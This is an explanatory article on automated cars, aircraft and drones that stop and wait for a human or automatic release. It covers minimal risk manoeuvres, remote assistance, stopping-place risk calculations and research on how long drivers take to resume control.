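# When automated vehicles and aircraft halt and wait for an override: response times, hold states and the cost of stopping

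## Terms and the cycle of halt, hold and release

Some automated road vehicles and aircraft stop, or stop making decisions, when they cannot safely continue alone, and resume only after a person or a second automatic system authorises the next step. Engineers build such functions into driverless taxis, cars that drive themselves on motorways, airliner autopilots and drones. The terms differ between fields, but the parts of the cycle are much the same, and an everyday case from road traffic contains most of them.

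Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat traffic lights that have lost power as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that entering the crossing is safe and appropriate, and the car waits for the answer. The company says the answer usually comes promptly, although during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025 requests came in faster than staff could handle them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a public account of that weekend, calls the request a "confirmation check" and attributes it to the company's caution during early deployment.

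In each episode, the automation detects uncertainty or a fault, halts, requests help, obtains a decision, receives a release and continues. A *halt* is the automation's decision to stop moving, or to stop deciding, because it cannot safely continue alone. The *hold* is the state after a halt, in which the vehicle or aircraft waits for someone or something to authorise the next step. That authorisation is the *release*, and the *hold time* runs from the halt to the release. A decision does not always lead to a release. For example, a remote worker who sees a fire engine approaching a crossing will keep an automated taxi where it is, and the hold continues.

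Published figures on hold time depend on when counting starts. California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance, so it does not count a hold that a worker ends after 20 seconds. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain a car needed the assistance it received unless an expert reviews each stop by hand.

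### Detecting the problem and stopping

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. The driving task includes controlling steering and speed, noticing and responding to objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. Both terms come from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, and most of the literature relies on that standard.

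*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car may have to stop. It sorts them into failures inside the domain (a hardware fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice), limits of the domain (such as misleading road markings), and events that the designers did not consider, such as passengers misbehaving. Kröger and Brettin drew the list from outside sources and their own experience and do not claim that it is complete. At the dark signal nothing has broken, and a person's confirmation can resolve the software's uncertainty. A failed power supply also stops the car, but remote confirmation cannot repair it.

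A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is how an automated vehicle, such as a car at motorway speed, brings itself to a stop when it cannot continue. The manoeuvre aims to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

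EU law refers to stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition", but Brettin and colleagues distinguish a safe state, which poses no unreasonable risk, from a minimal risk condition, which may be only the best of several bad places to stop. The usual example of the latter is a car standing in a motorway lane. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this way of stopping can be unsafe.

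Standards bodies have been moving towards more modest wording. In January 2020, BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June the entry referred only to stopping "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The United Nations rules of 2026 go further and use the term "mitigated" risk condition. A proposed correction to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end fully stopped with the parking brake on. It may be in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot, so a mitigated risk condition can still include a stop in traffic.

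These rules are not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) gave the contracting parties six months to object in a treaty notice of 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do.

### Who has to respond

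SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for the cycle of halt and release, and they are easiest to tell apart by who must respond when the system cannot continue.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must monitor it continuously and be ready to take control at any time, whether or not a warning sounds. Because the driver still performs part of the driving task, SAE does not call a Level 2 product an automated driving system.

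At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, and the driver must respond when it issues a *takeover request*, the signal that asks a driver or pilot to resume manual control. *Takeover time* runs from that request, or from the critical event, to the human's first control action. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment human control is needed. Suppose a car issues the request eight seconds before it reaches a closed lane, and the driver first touches the brake three seconds later. The takeover time is three seconds and the time budget is eight, which leaves five seconds for everything else the driver has to do. The car is normally still moving during this period, so takeover time and hold time are different measurements. If the driver never responds, the car may have to stop by itself, and BSI lists this failure to respond among the reasons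 for a minimal risk condition.

At Level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. Usually nobody is in the vehicle to take over, as Hans and Walter (2025) note in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, so any human help comes by radio or on foot. According to SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposed clarification of the UN guidance, a feature that has left its domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it relies on a human fallback.

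### Assistance and driving from a distance

A remote operator can advise the car or drive it from outside. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, separate the two by where the vehicle uses the operator's message. Driving software builds a picture of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move ("Sense"), selects an action, a path and a speed profile ("Plan"), and turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking ("Act"). If the vehicle uses the message only at Sense or Plan, the operator is giving *remote assistance*, which means advice or confirmation while the automated driving system keeps driving. If the message goes to the controllers or actuators at Act, the operator is doing *remote driving*, which means steering, braking and accelerating the vehicle.

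The type of controls the operator uses doesn't matter under this test. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to direct the car straight on. If the software uses this input only as information that the object is harmless, then plans and drives the path itself, the operator has assisted rather than driven. The confirmation at the dark signal is a simpler example of assistance, since the taxi drives itself across the junction.

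An operator who assists a car can still have much of a driver's responsibility. The operator may tell the car to ignore an object it has detected, or send it into an area it would have avoided. Outside its domain, the car can no longer reliably avoid collisions, and Shi and colleagues require the operator to monitor it continuously there. They classify releasing a manoeuvre as assistance, but a 2025 proposal they review, by Wolf and others, uses a separate term, "remote intervention", for releasing a vehicle to continue its ride, ordering a safe stop or switching the automation off.

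Hans and Walter write that remote assistance works only when the car is standing still, whereas a remote driver can take over while it is moving, before a difficult stretch. That would make holds an unavoidable part of remote assistance. However, Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the definition by Shi and colleagues does not require the car to stand still. The claim is better read as a description of current designs than as a limit on what remote assistance can be.

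Either kind of help can fail partway through. Brettin and colleagues describe a car whose connection degrades while an operator is guiding it through a construction site outside its domain. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system cannot perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre in conditions it was not designed for. They would therefore allow remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can still bring the car to an adequate stop.

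### Holding on the road and in the air

A stopped car needs no energy to stay where it is, so in a suitable place its hold can last for hours. The danger comes mainly from other traffic. Kröger and Brettin warn that even a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, and they advise ending the stop as quickly as possible.

An aeroplane cannot halt in flight, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. When its automation cannot continue, it hands control to a pilot, circles, diverts to another airport or lands. Circling is the nearest equivalent to a car's hold, and it burns fuel.

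Aviation has its own terms for failure because an aeroplane in flight must reach a suitable place before it can stop safely. A *fail-passive* system is designed to disconnect after a fault without causing a dangerous movement, leaving the task to someone else. A *fail-operational* system is designed to continue the task after a fault. Disconnecting may be enough when a pilot is at the controls and the aircraft has plenty of height, but a few seconds before touchdown in fog, the pilot has very little time to take over. Road engineers more often use "fail-safe", which in the taxonomy that Brettin and colleagues adopt means that a faulty system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. A car can often do this by stopping in a suitable place.

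A multirotor, the common small drone with several upward-facing propellers, falls in between. It can stop in mid-air and hover, which looks like a car's hold, but hovering drains the battery. The longest hold it can afford is roughly

(energy left − energy for the flight to a landing place − reserve) ÷ power used in hovering.

If a drone has enough charge to hover for 20 minutes, the flight back would use the equivalent of six, and the operator keeps two in reserve, the drone can wait up to 12 minutes for an answer. The same calculation applies to the fuel of an aeroplane in a holding pattern. The time limit becomes pressing after a *lost link*, the loss of the radio connection between an uncrewed aircraft and its remote pilot, because the pilot can no longer send the release. The aircraft then needs stored instructions for what to do when its time runs out.

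### Releasing the hold and continuing

A release does not always return the vehicle to what it was doing. In Kröger and Brettin's account, the operator of a stopped car can leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" a short way to a better place. The choice depends on whether the cause of the stop has gone and on the risk of moving. For example, a car that stopped on a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain can drive again when the rain ends, but joining fast traffic from a standstill may be more dangerous than staying put.

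The legal conditions for restarting vary with the use. For automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lets a vehicle leave the minimal risk condition if a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away. Remote confirmation does not help a car that cannot move under its own control. Waymo sends people to retrieve such cars, and during the San Francisco blackout first responders moved two of its vehicles by hand.

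| Who can release the hold | How the hold ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Takes manual control or confirms that the car may go on | A driver takes over a self-parking car that has stopped |
| Pilot | Takes manual control or selects the next flight path | A pilot directs an aeroplane out of a holding pattern |
| Remote operator | Confirms a manoeuvre, supplies information or drives from a distance | A remote worker confirms that a taxi may pass a dark signal |
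| On-site crew | Repairs, moves or removes the vehicle | A retrieval team collects a stranded taxi |
| Second automatic system | Checks the situation separately and authorises the next step | An automated remote operator, which Shi and colleagues mention as a future concept |

Time lost in a hold reduces *availability*, the share of intended operating time in which the system can do its job. A taxi that should work for ten hours but stops five times for three minutes each to wait for an answer loses 15 of its 600 minutes, so its availability is 97.5 per cent if nothing else goes wrong. This figure excludes the time lost by drivers queuing behind the taxi.

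## Deciding when to halt and where to stop

An automated vehicle that halts loses time, and if it stops in a bad place, other traffic may hit it. Its designers must decide what should make it halt and where it should stop. These decisions depend on each other, because uncertainty that justifies a one-minute stop beside a quiet kerb may not justify one in a motorway lane.

### What triggers a halt

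Of the reasons for a halt that Kröger and Brettin collected, 17 are failures within the operational design domain, four concern its limits and six are events that the design did not consider. The largest group includes equipment faults, such as a failed power supply or a software error, and difficult surroundings, such as fog banks, flooding, objects on the road and other people's traffic violations. These are separate engineering problems, because a car can detect a failed power supply by checking itself but can detect fog only by measuring how much less its sensors pick up.

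The limits of the domain are simpler in principle, because the designer writes them down and the software compares them with what it measures. Events that the designer did not consider have no dedicated detector. According to Kröger and Brettin, these include hazards stronger than the designers assumed, changed conditions that no update has taken into account, and combinations of events that nobody imagined. The car may detect such an event only through a fall in the software's confidence, or not at all.

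*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when the system reaches a boundary of its domain or when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task. After a traffic accident, the system must aim for a minimal risk condition. Passengers must be able to request a stop. If a fault does not significantly impair the system, the regulation requires only a safe response, so a car that has lost one of several overlapping sensors may be able to continue.

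The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain, which partly determines how often the car stops. If a company declares its cars fit only for light rain, they will halt in every downpour. The system must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light and road type, and must also anticipate leaving its domain. A car that learns of roadworks two kilometres ahead can take another route or stop in a lay-by, but if it first detects them at the cones, it may only be able to stop in its own lane.

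These performance requirements include no separate trigger for uncertainty inside the domain, such as uncertainty about how a taxi should proceed at a dark traffic signal, so the designer has to supply one.

### Setting a confidence threshold

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which halted cars caused trouble, lists three tasks for which driving software estimates its own confidence: detecting objects, forecasting their paths and planning the car's motion. The software compares such an estimate with a threshold to decide whether to halt. If it estimates a 0.97 probability that the path is clear and the threshold is 0.99, the car halts. With a higher threshold, the car misses fewer hazards but halts needlessly more often.

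Published threshold values are hard to find, so this example uses invented figures. In it, 100 of 100,000 ambiguous scenes contain a real hazard.

| Car halts when confidence is below | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70 | 30 | 210 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 10 | 690 |
| 0.999 | 98 | 2 | 2,682 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 catches 20 more hazards and adds 480 needless halts, or 24 for each extra hazard caught. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 catches eight more hazards and adds 1,992 needless halts, or 249 for each. At 0.999, only about one halt in 28 is for a real hazard. Most halts are needless even with good software because real hazards are rare.

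The example also assumes that the software is well calibrated, meaning that the path is clear in 97 per cent of the scenes it scores at 0.97. The method fails when the software gives a high score to a scene where the path is blocked. For example, if it misclassifies a pale trailer as open sky and reports 0.9999, the car drives on under every threshold in the table.

Checking again can prevent some needless halts without missing more hazards. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking include a version of this. If a car only appears to leave its domain, for instance because of a brief error in its estimated position, and then confirms that it is still inside, it may continue its trip at once. The delay matters little in a car park, where the rules cap the speed at 30 km/h and a car covers about eight metres in a second. At 130 km/h it covers 36 metres in a second, so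 taking that long to confirm may leave too little room for a gentle stop.

### Comparing stopping places

Kröger and Brettin regard stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe and the hard shoulder as usually the least risky place to stop, especially on a motorway. In a city, the speed difference between the stopped car and the traffic is smaller, and drivers are more used to meeting stationary vehicles. Kröger and Brettin still advise moving the car out of a city lane if the move itself is not too dangerous.

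By a rough calculation, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 180 metres to stop from 130 km/h, but only about 44 metres from 50 km/h. A car stopped just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill may not be visible from 180 metres away.

Kröger and Brettin argue from such differences in speed but give no crash rates, and the risk levels in their diagram are illustrative. For simplicity, they group rural roads with city streets. This seems to understate the risk on rural roads, where traffic can be nearly as fast as on a motorway and there is often no shoulder.

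A car that stops on a city street can harm people by getting in the way of other vehicles. Tandon and colleagues recount a 2026 report from Austin, Texas, that a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. During severe weather there in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as part of their safety response and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues chose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases illustrate how a stop can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

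A damaged car may be unable to reach the best place to stop. ISO's standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres by type, and the two simplest are a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A car that can no longer sense what is beside it may have to use one of these, because changing lanes blind could be worse. In BSI's examples, a motorway vehicle with a minor sensor fault stops on the hard shoulder, while an urban shuttle with a damaged lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, halts immediately. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium also accepted, in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), that stopping in the vehicle's path is sometimes the preferred or only option.

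A mandatory Chinese standard, which takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027, specifies where a Level 3 car should stop if its driver fails to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, the car may stop in its own lane.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal for a finer ranking that includes the vehicle's current position, an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. A ranking needs to take account of the reason for the halt as well as the road, because the hospital would suit a passenger with chest pains but would be a bad place to leave a car with a dead battery.

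### What EU law requires of the stop

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It must stop in the "safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. At 4.0 m/s², a car needs about 163 metres and nine seconds to stop from 130 km/h, and about 24 metres and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to respond. The regulation permits harder braking after a severe failure, and if a fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for their remaining performance.

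A test can check the deceleration limit because it is a number, but finding the "safest possible place" means comparing the places available. The performance requirements contain no ranking of places, no distance the car should travel to find a better one, and no maximum risk for the place it chooses. A car with only bad options can therefore comply by choosing the least bad one.

The regulation also allows a stop in two stages. After the car has come to rest, an operator may request that it move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. At that speed, covering 100 metres takes a minute, which may be reasonable in a side street but leaves a car exposed in a motorway lane. Moving can also cause harm directly, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision in October 2023.

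### When the least risky stop is still too risky

Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. They argue that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere safe. They also note that SAE's standard treats stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which the standard distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

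Whether a stop is acceptable depends on more than the single event. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) treats such stops as a way to keep an automated vehicle inside its domain, and calls for a hierarchy of stopping conditions to match different kinds of damage. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, the paper judges a minimal risk condition by considering together how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky the position is, and how reliably someone or something resolves the situation.

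Kröger and Brettin's summary contains no formula, but the simplest way to combine the three is to multiply them:

crashes per driving hour = halts per hour × crash chance per minute in that position × average minutes until the hold ends.

A stopping place that is tolerable for a rare breakdown may be intolerable for a daily confirmation request. Suppose a car stopped in a lane has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a crash each minute, and each stop lasts ten minutes. If the car stops once every 1,000 driving hours, its stops add one crash per 100 million driving hours. If it stops every ten hours, they add one crash per million.

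The three factors also affect one another. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time, close together in narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and could not clear the road, according to a California court case that Tandon and colleagues cite. When many cars halt at once, they need the same kerb space and helpers, so both the position and the resolution may get worse. Kröger and Brettin raise a similar concern about a fleet trying to use one road shoulder.

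EU law points towards this kind of total, because it defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk for occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manually driven cars also break down in dangerous places, so one dangerous stop does not necessarily make an automated car unreasonably risky. But an automated car also halts when its system is uncertain and a human driver would not be, and those halts count towards its total.

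Regulators may lack the data to calculate it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE objected in April 2026 that the new United Nations rules neither define an "unsafe stop location" nor require a manufacturer to report a stop in one. A manufacturer must report certain failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place may go unreported.

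### How long a halt remains worthwhile

The case for a halt weakens with every minute of the hold. Suppose that driving on through an ambiguous scene carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, while standing in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per minute. If the crashes are equally severe and waiting removes the doubt completely, the risks are equal after

(1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000 per minute) = 10 minutes.

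Halting is safer only if the hold is shorter than that. If standing in the lane is ten times as dangerous, the limit falls to one minute. All figures in this table are assumed.

| Crash chance per minute while stopped | Limit if driving on carries a 1 in 100,000 chance | Limit if driving on carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
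| 1 in 100,000 | 1 minute | 6 seconds |

A single confidence threshold cannot suit every situation. Halting for small doubts makes sense in a sheltered spot where help comes quickly. In a fast lane, or when remote staff are slow to answer, it may be better to respond to the same doubt by slowing down, or by driving on to a more suitable place before stopping.

The calculation favours halting because it leaves out several drawbacks. Braking to a stop can itself cause a rear-end crash. If that risk is 4 in 1,000,000, it cancels 40 per cent of the benefit and cuts the ten-minute limit to six. If waiting removes only half of the original danger, the limit in the basic case falls to five minutes. If a crash with the stopped car would be three times as severe as the crash that the halt avoids, the limit is three minutes and 20 seconds. None of these figures includes harm to third parties, such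 as a patient whose ambulance cannot get past.

Whether a policy of halting reduces risk depends on the average hold time, which a few very long holds can dominate. Suppose nine holds out of ten end after one minute and the tenth lasts 100 minutes. The average is then 10.9 minutes, so under the original assumptions the policy adds slightly more risk than it removes, even though the typical hold is far below the limit. A company that reports only its median response time could easily miss this.

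Researchers have begun to build similar comparisons into driving software. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at risk of both hitting a jaywalking pedestrian and being hit by the vehicle behind it. Their framework sets numerical limits for several levels of injury and adapts the car's driving to the situation. Applying the method to holds would require reliable crash rates for stopped vehicles, broken down by road, speed and position.

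### Driving only where the vehicle could stop acceptably

Kröger and Brettin suggest that an automated car should perhaps not enter an area where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable state, even if it can drive there. Brettin and colleagues would apply this limit to both remote operation and automated driving. The idea is attractive because designers would have to think about the stop before the trip begins.

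If the rule covered every conceivable fault, it would exclude most roads, because a sudden loss of power can leave a car in any lane, and Kröger and Brettin regard a motorway lane as usually unsafe. The rule therefore needs a maximum acceptable probability of an unsafe stop, above which a road is excluded.

The rule would also reduce coverage, especially on bridges, in tunnels, and at roadworks without a shoulder. It would affect a larger share of trips than the share of road it excludes. Suppose it excludes 2 per cent of road segments and an average trip uses 20 segments. If the excluded segments are randomly distributed, the chance that a trip avoids all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. About a third of trips would need a detour or could not run. Real exclusions would cluster, and many cars could find a way round them, so the true loss might be much smaller. It might also be larger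 in a city where every route to the airport runs through the same tunnel.

The three-part test gives a less drastic answer. At 80 km/h, a car crosses a two-kilometre tunnel without a shoulder in 90 seconds. If it halts once in 1,000 driving hours, it will halt in the tunnel once in 40,000 crossings. If each stop lasts ten minutes and the chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000 per minute stopped, the stops add one crash in 400 million crossings. A car that halts every ten hours would add one in four million. A regulator could reasonably admit the first car and exclude the second, although both would stop in the same place.

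A total ban also ignores the risk to passengers if they drive through the tunnel themselves instead. Conditional entry looks more promising. Before the tunnel, the car would check its sensors, brakes and radio link, confirm that traffic is moving at the far end, and wait outside if anything is in doubt. It would miss some trips on bad days but could still use the tunnel the rest of the time.

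## Handing control to a driver in the vehicle

A Level 3 car can usually ask the driver on board to take over before it resorts to stopping. How well this works depends on how quickly someone who has been reading or watching a film can start driving again, and on how well they then drive. Researchers have measured response time much more often than driving quality.

### From the alert to stable control

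Suppose a driver is typing a message on a phone when the car issues a takeover request because of a lane closure. The driver notices the alert, looks up at the road, puts down the phone to free both hands for the wheel, and moves a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, the driver works out which lane is closing and whether there is a gap in the next one. The driver then starts to steer or brake, and needs some time after that to settle the car into a steady path. These steps overlap, and some drivers may brake before they understand why the car issued the request.

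Most of these steps have their own measure. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four that Gold and others described in 2013: the time until the driver's gaze responds, until the eyes are on the road, until the hands are on the wheel, and until the driver intervenes. Other experimenters time the first mirror check or the start of a lane change. No instrument records when the driver understands the situation, so researchers infer it from signs such as mirror checks. They judge whether control is stable from the car's position in its lane and how much the driver moves the steering wheel.

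Takeover time covers only the steps up to the driver's first action, and studies define that action differently. Zhang and colleagues accepted braking, steering or pressing a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, counted only the first conscious input, which experimenters usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a review of 36 simulator papers, used the first manual input to the wheel or pedals. A light touch on the wheel can therefore end the measured takeover time in one experiment but not in another.

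### How long drivers take

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues combines 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition. These means average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the fastest experiments, participants had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it. The overall mean of 2.72 seconds depends on which experiments researchers chose to run, so designers should not treat it as the time a typical driver needs.

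Zhang and colleagues gave every study equal weight so that a few experiments with more than 100 participants would not dominate the many with about 20. Ten studies reported only a median. Because a few slow responses pull the mean above the median, the researchers multiplied those medians by 1.123 to estimate the means, a factor they derived from 14 studies that reported both.

They then analysed the data in three ways. A within-study analysis compared conditions in the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. This supports conclusions about cause, but each comparison rests on only four to 17 studies. A between-study analysis correlated the conditions with the mean times across all the experiments. This uses much more data but does not separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together. A mixed-effects model estimated several effects at once, with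 a separate term for each study to account for peculiarities of its equipment or procedure.

The model predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time:

ln(takeover time) = constant + effect of condition 1 + effect of condition 2 + …

The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies the time in seconds. The estimated mean is 2.15 seconds for the reference case, which is a Level 3 or higher system with an audible alert, an urgent situation, a visual task, free hands and no other road users to consider. A handheld device adds 0.231 to the logarithm, which multiplies the time by e^0.231, or about 1.26, and gives 2.71 seconds. Having to consider other road users multiplies the time by 1.20. With both, the estimate is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds.

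| Comparison | Difference within studies | Averages across all studies | Model estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld device or none | +1.33 s | 3.61 s or 2.54 s | 2.71 s or 2.15 s |
| Low or high urgency | +1.35 s (large or small time budget) | 3.95 s or 2.25 s | 3.43 s or 2.15 s |
| Visual task or none | +0.29 s (hands-free tasks only) | 2.89 s or 2.49 s | 2.15 s or 1.95 s |
| Audible alert or none | −1.41 s (compared with a visual-only alert) | 2.80 s or 2.33 s | 2.15 s or 2.66 s |
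| Other road users or none | +0.49 s | 2.93 s or 2.67 s | 2.58 s or 2.15 s |

The within-study figures for audible alerts and for traffic each come from five or fewer studies.

The three methods give very similar results for handheld devices. Part of the reason is mechanical. In a separate experiment by some of the same researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the alert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not hold devices if they may have to take over urgently, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

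Averaged across studies, takeover times are longer in experiments with audible alerts, which contradicts the results of the other two methods. This is probably because researchers studying Level 3 and above used audible alerts more often, and also gave people more time and more distracting tasks. Once the model accounts for such differences, sound shortens the takeover, and a vibrating seat or wheel helps by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that advises against visual-only requests, because a driver looking at a screen may miss them.

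Experience also had a large effect. Participants took over about one second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Liang and colleagues list one experiment in which older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, and another in which age made no significant difference.

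Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later carried out a meta-regression of 51 studies, announced by NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. Its results agree with some of these findings and contradict others. Takeover requests shortened takeover time by about 65 per cent compared with no alert, and head-up displays shortened it by about 15 per cent. Heavier traffic also shortened it, by about 11 per cent for each step up in volume, whereas Zhang's team found that heavier traffic lengthened it.

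Both results have a plausible explanation. Sekadakis and Yannis suggest that busy traffic makes drivers more attentive before the request arrives, while Zhang's team suggests that drivers need longer to scan a busy road after it arrives. Which effect is larger may depend on how absorbed the driver was in another task. The two analyses also differ on urgency. Urgent requests lengthened takeover time by about 37 per cent in the Athens analysis, but urgent situations shortened it in the earlier one. Part of this difference may come from how each team classified its studies, since an urgent-sounding alert is not the same as a nearby obstacle.

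### Why a longer time budget helps although drivers respond later

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Summala's distinction, originally about ordinary driving, between how fast people can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. With plenty of time, a driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls.

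When drivers are given a longer time budget, most of the extra time is still left after they take over. A 2024 experiment by Wu and others, listed by Liang and colleagues, tested four time budgets at 60 km/h. The last column of the table shows the budget minus the mean takeover time.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left after the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
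| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Raising the budget from 3 to 11 seconds delayed the first action by 1.40 seconds, but left the driver 6.60 more seconds to steer, brake or change lanes. The size of the delay varies between analyses, but in each one the budget grows by more than the takeover time. In a review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton, the mean takeover time rose from 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget, so drivers used nearly half the additional time. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate an increase of only 1.8 per cent per additional second of budget, or about 0.05 seconds for a driver who takes 2.72 seconds.

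Researchers do not agree on how much time drivers need to take control. Liang and colleagues found recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but Gold and others observed that drivers understood the situation poorly when given that long. In another review, Walch and others considered 10 seconds adequate.

Liang and colleagues divide the budget into the takeover time and the buffer left after it. In the experiments in their table that reported takeover times, the recommended budgets imply averages of 2.65 seconds for the takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That inference is weak, because experimenters can recommend only budgets near those they tested. Several of the studies compared two budgets, such as 4 and 7 seconds, and recommended the longer one. In a better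 test, which varied the buffer itself between 3 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate.

A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, but their curve has no numbers on its axes. Drivers who see no reason to respond to an early request may think it is a false alarm and might ignore it. The best budget may depend on the driver and the speed. In one experiment, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

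### Acting quickly without understanding

A driver can brake hard half a second after an alert without knowing that a lorry is close behind. Judged by takeover time alone, this would be an excellent response. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered violently. They did not analyse takeover quality themselves, but they argue that a short takeover time should not necessarily be a design target.

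The Athens meta-regression had similar results. According to NRSO, shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration, more variable lane position and moderately higher crash rates. A close obstacle forces a driver both to act sooner and to manoeuvre more sharply, so this does not prove that responding quickly causes crashes. But a car maker can't use fast responses as evidence that drivers are taking over safely.

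Having hands on the wheel is an even weaker sign that a driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore stop timing at the first conscious input instead. But a steering angle of 2 degrees is only a rough sign of a conscious decision, since a startled driver can turn the wheel that far by accident.

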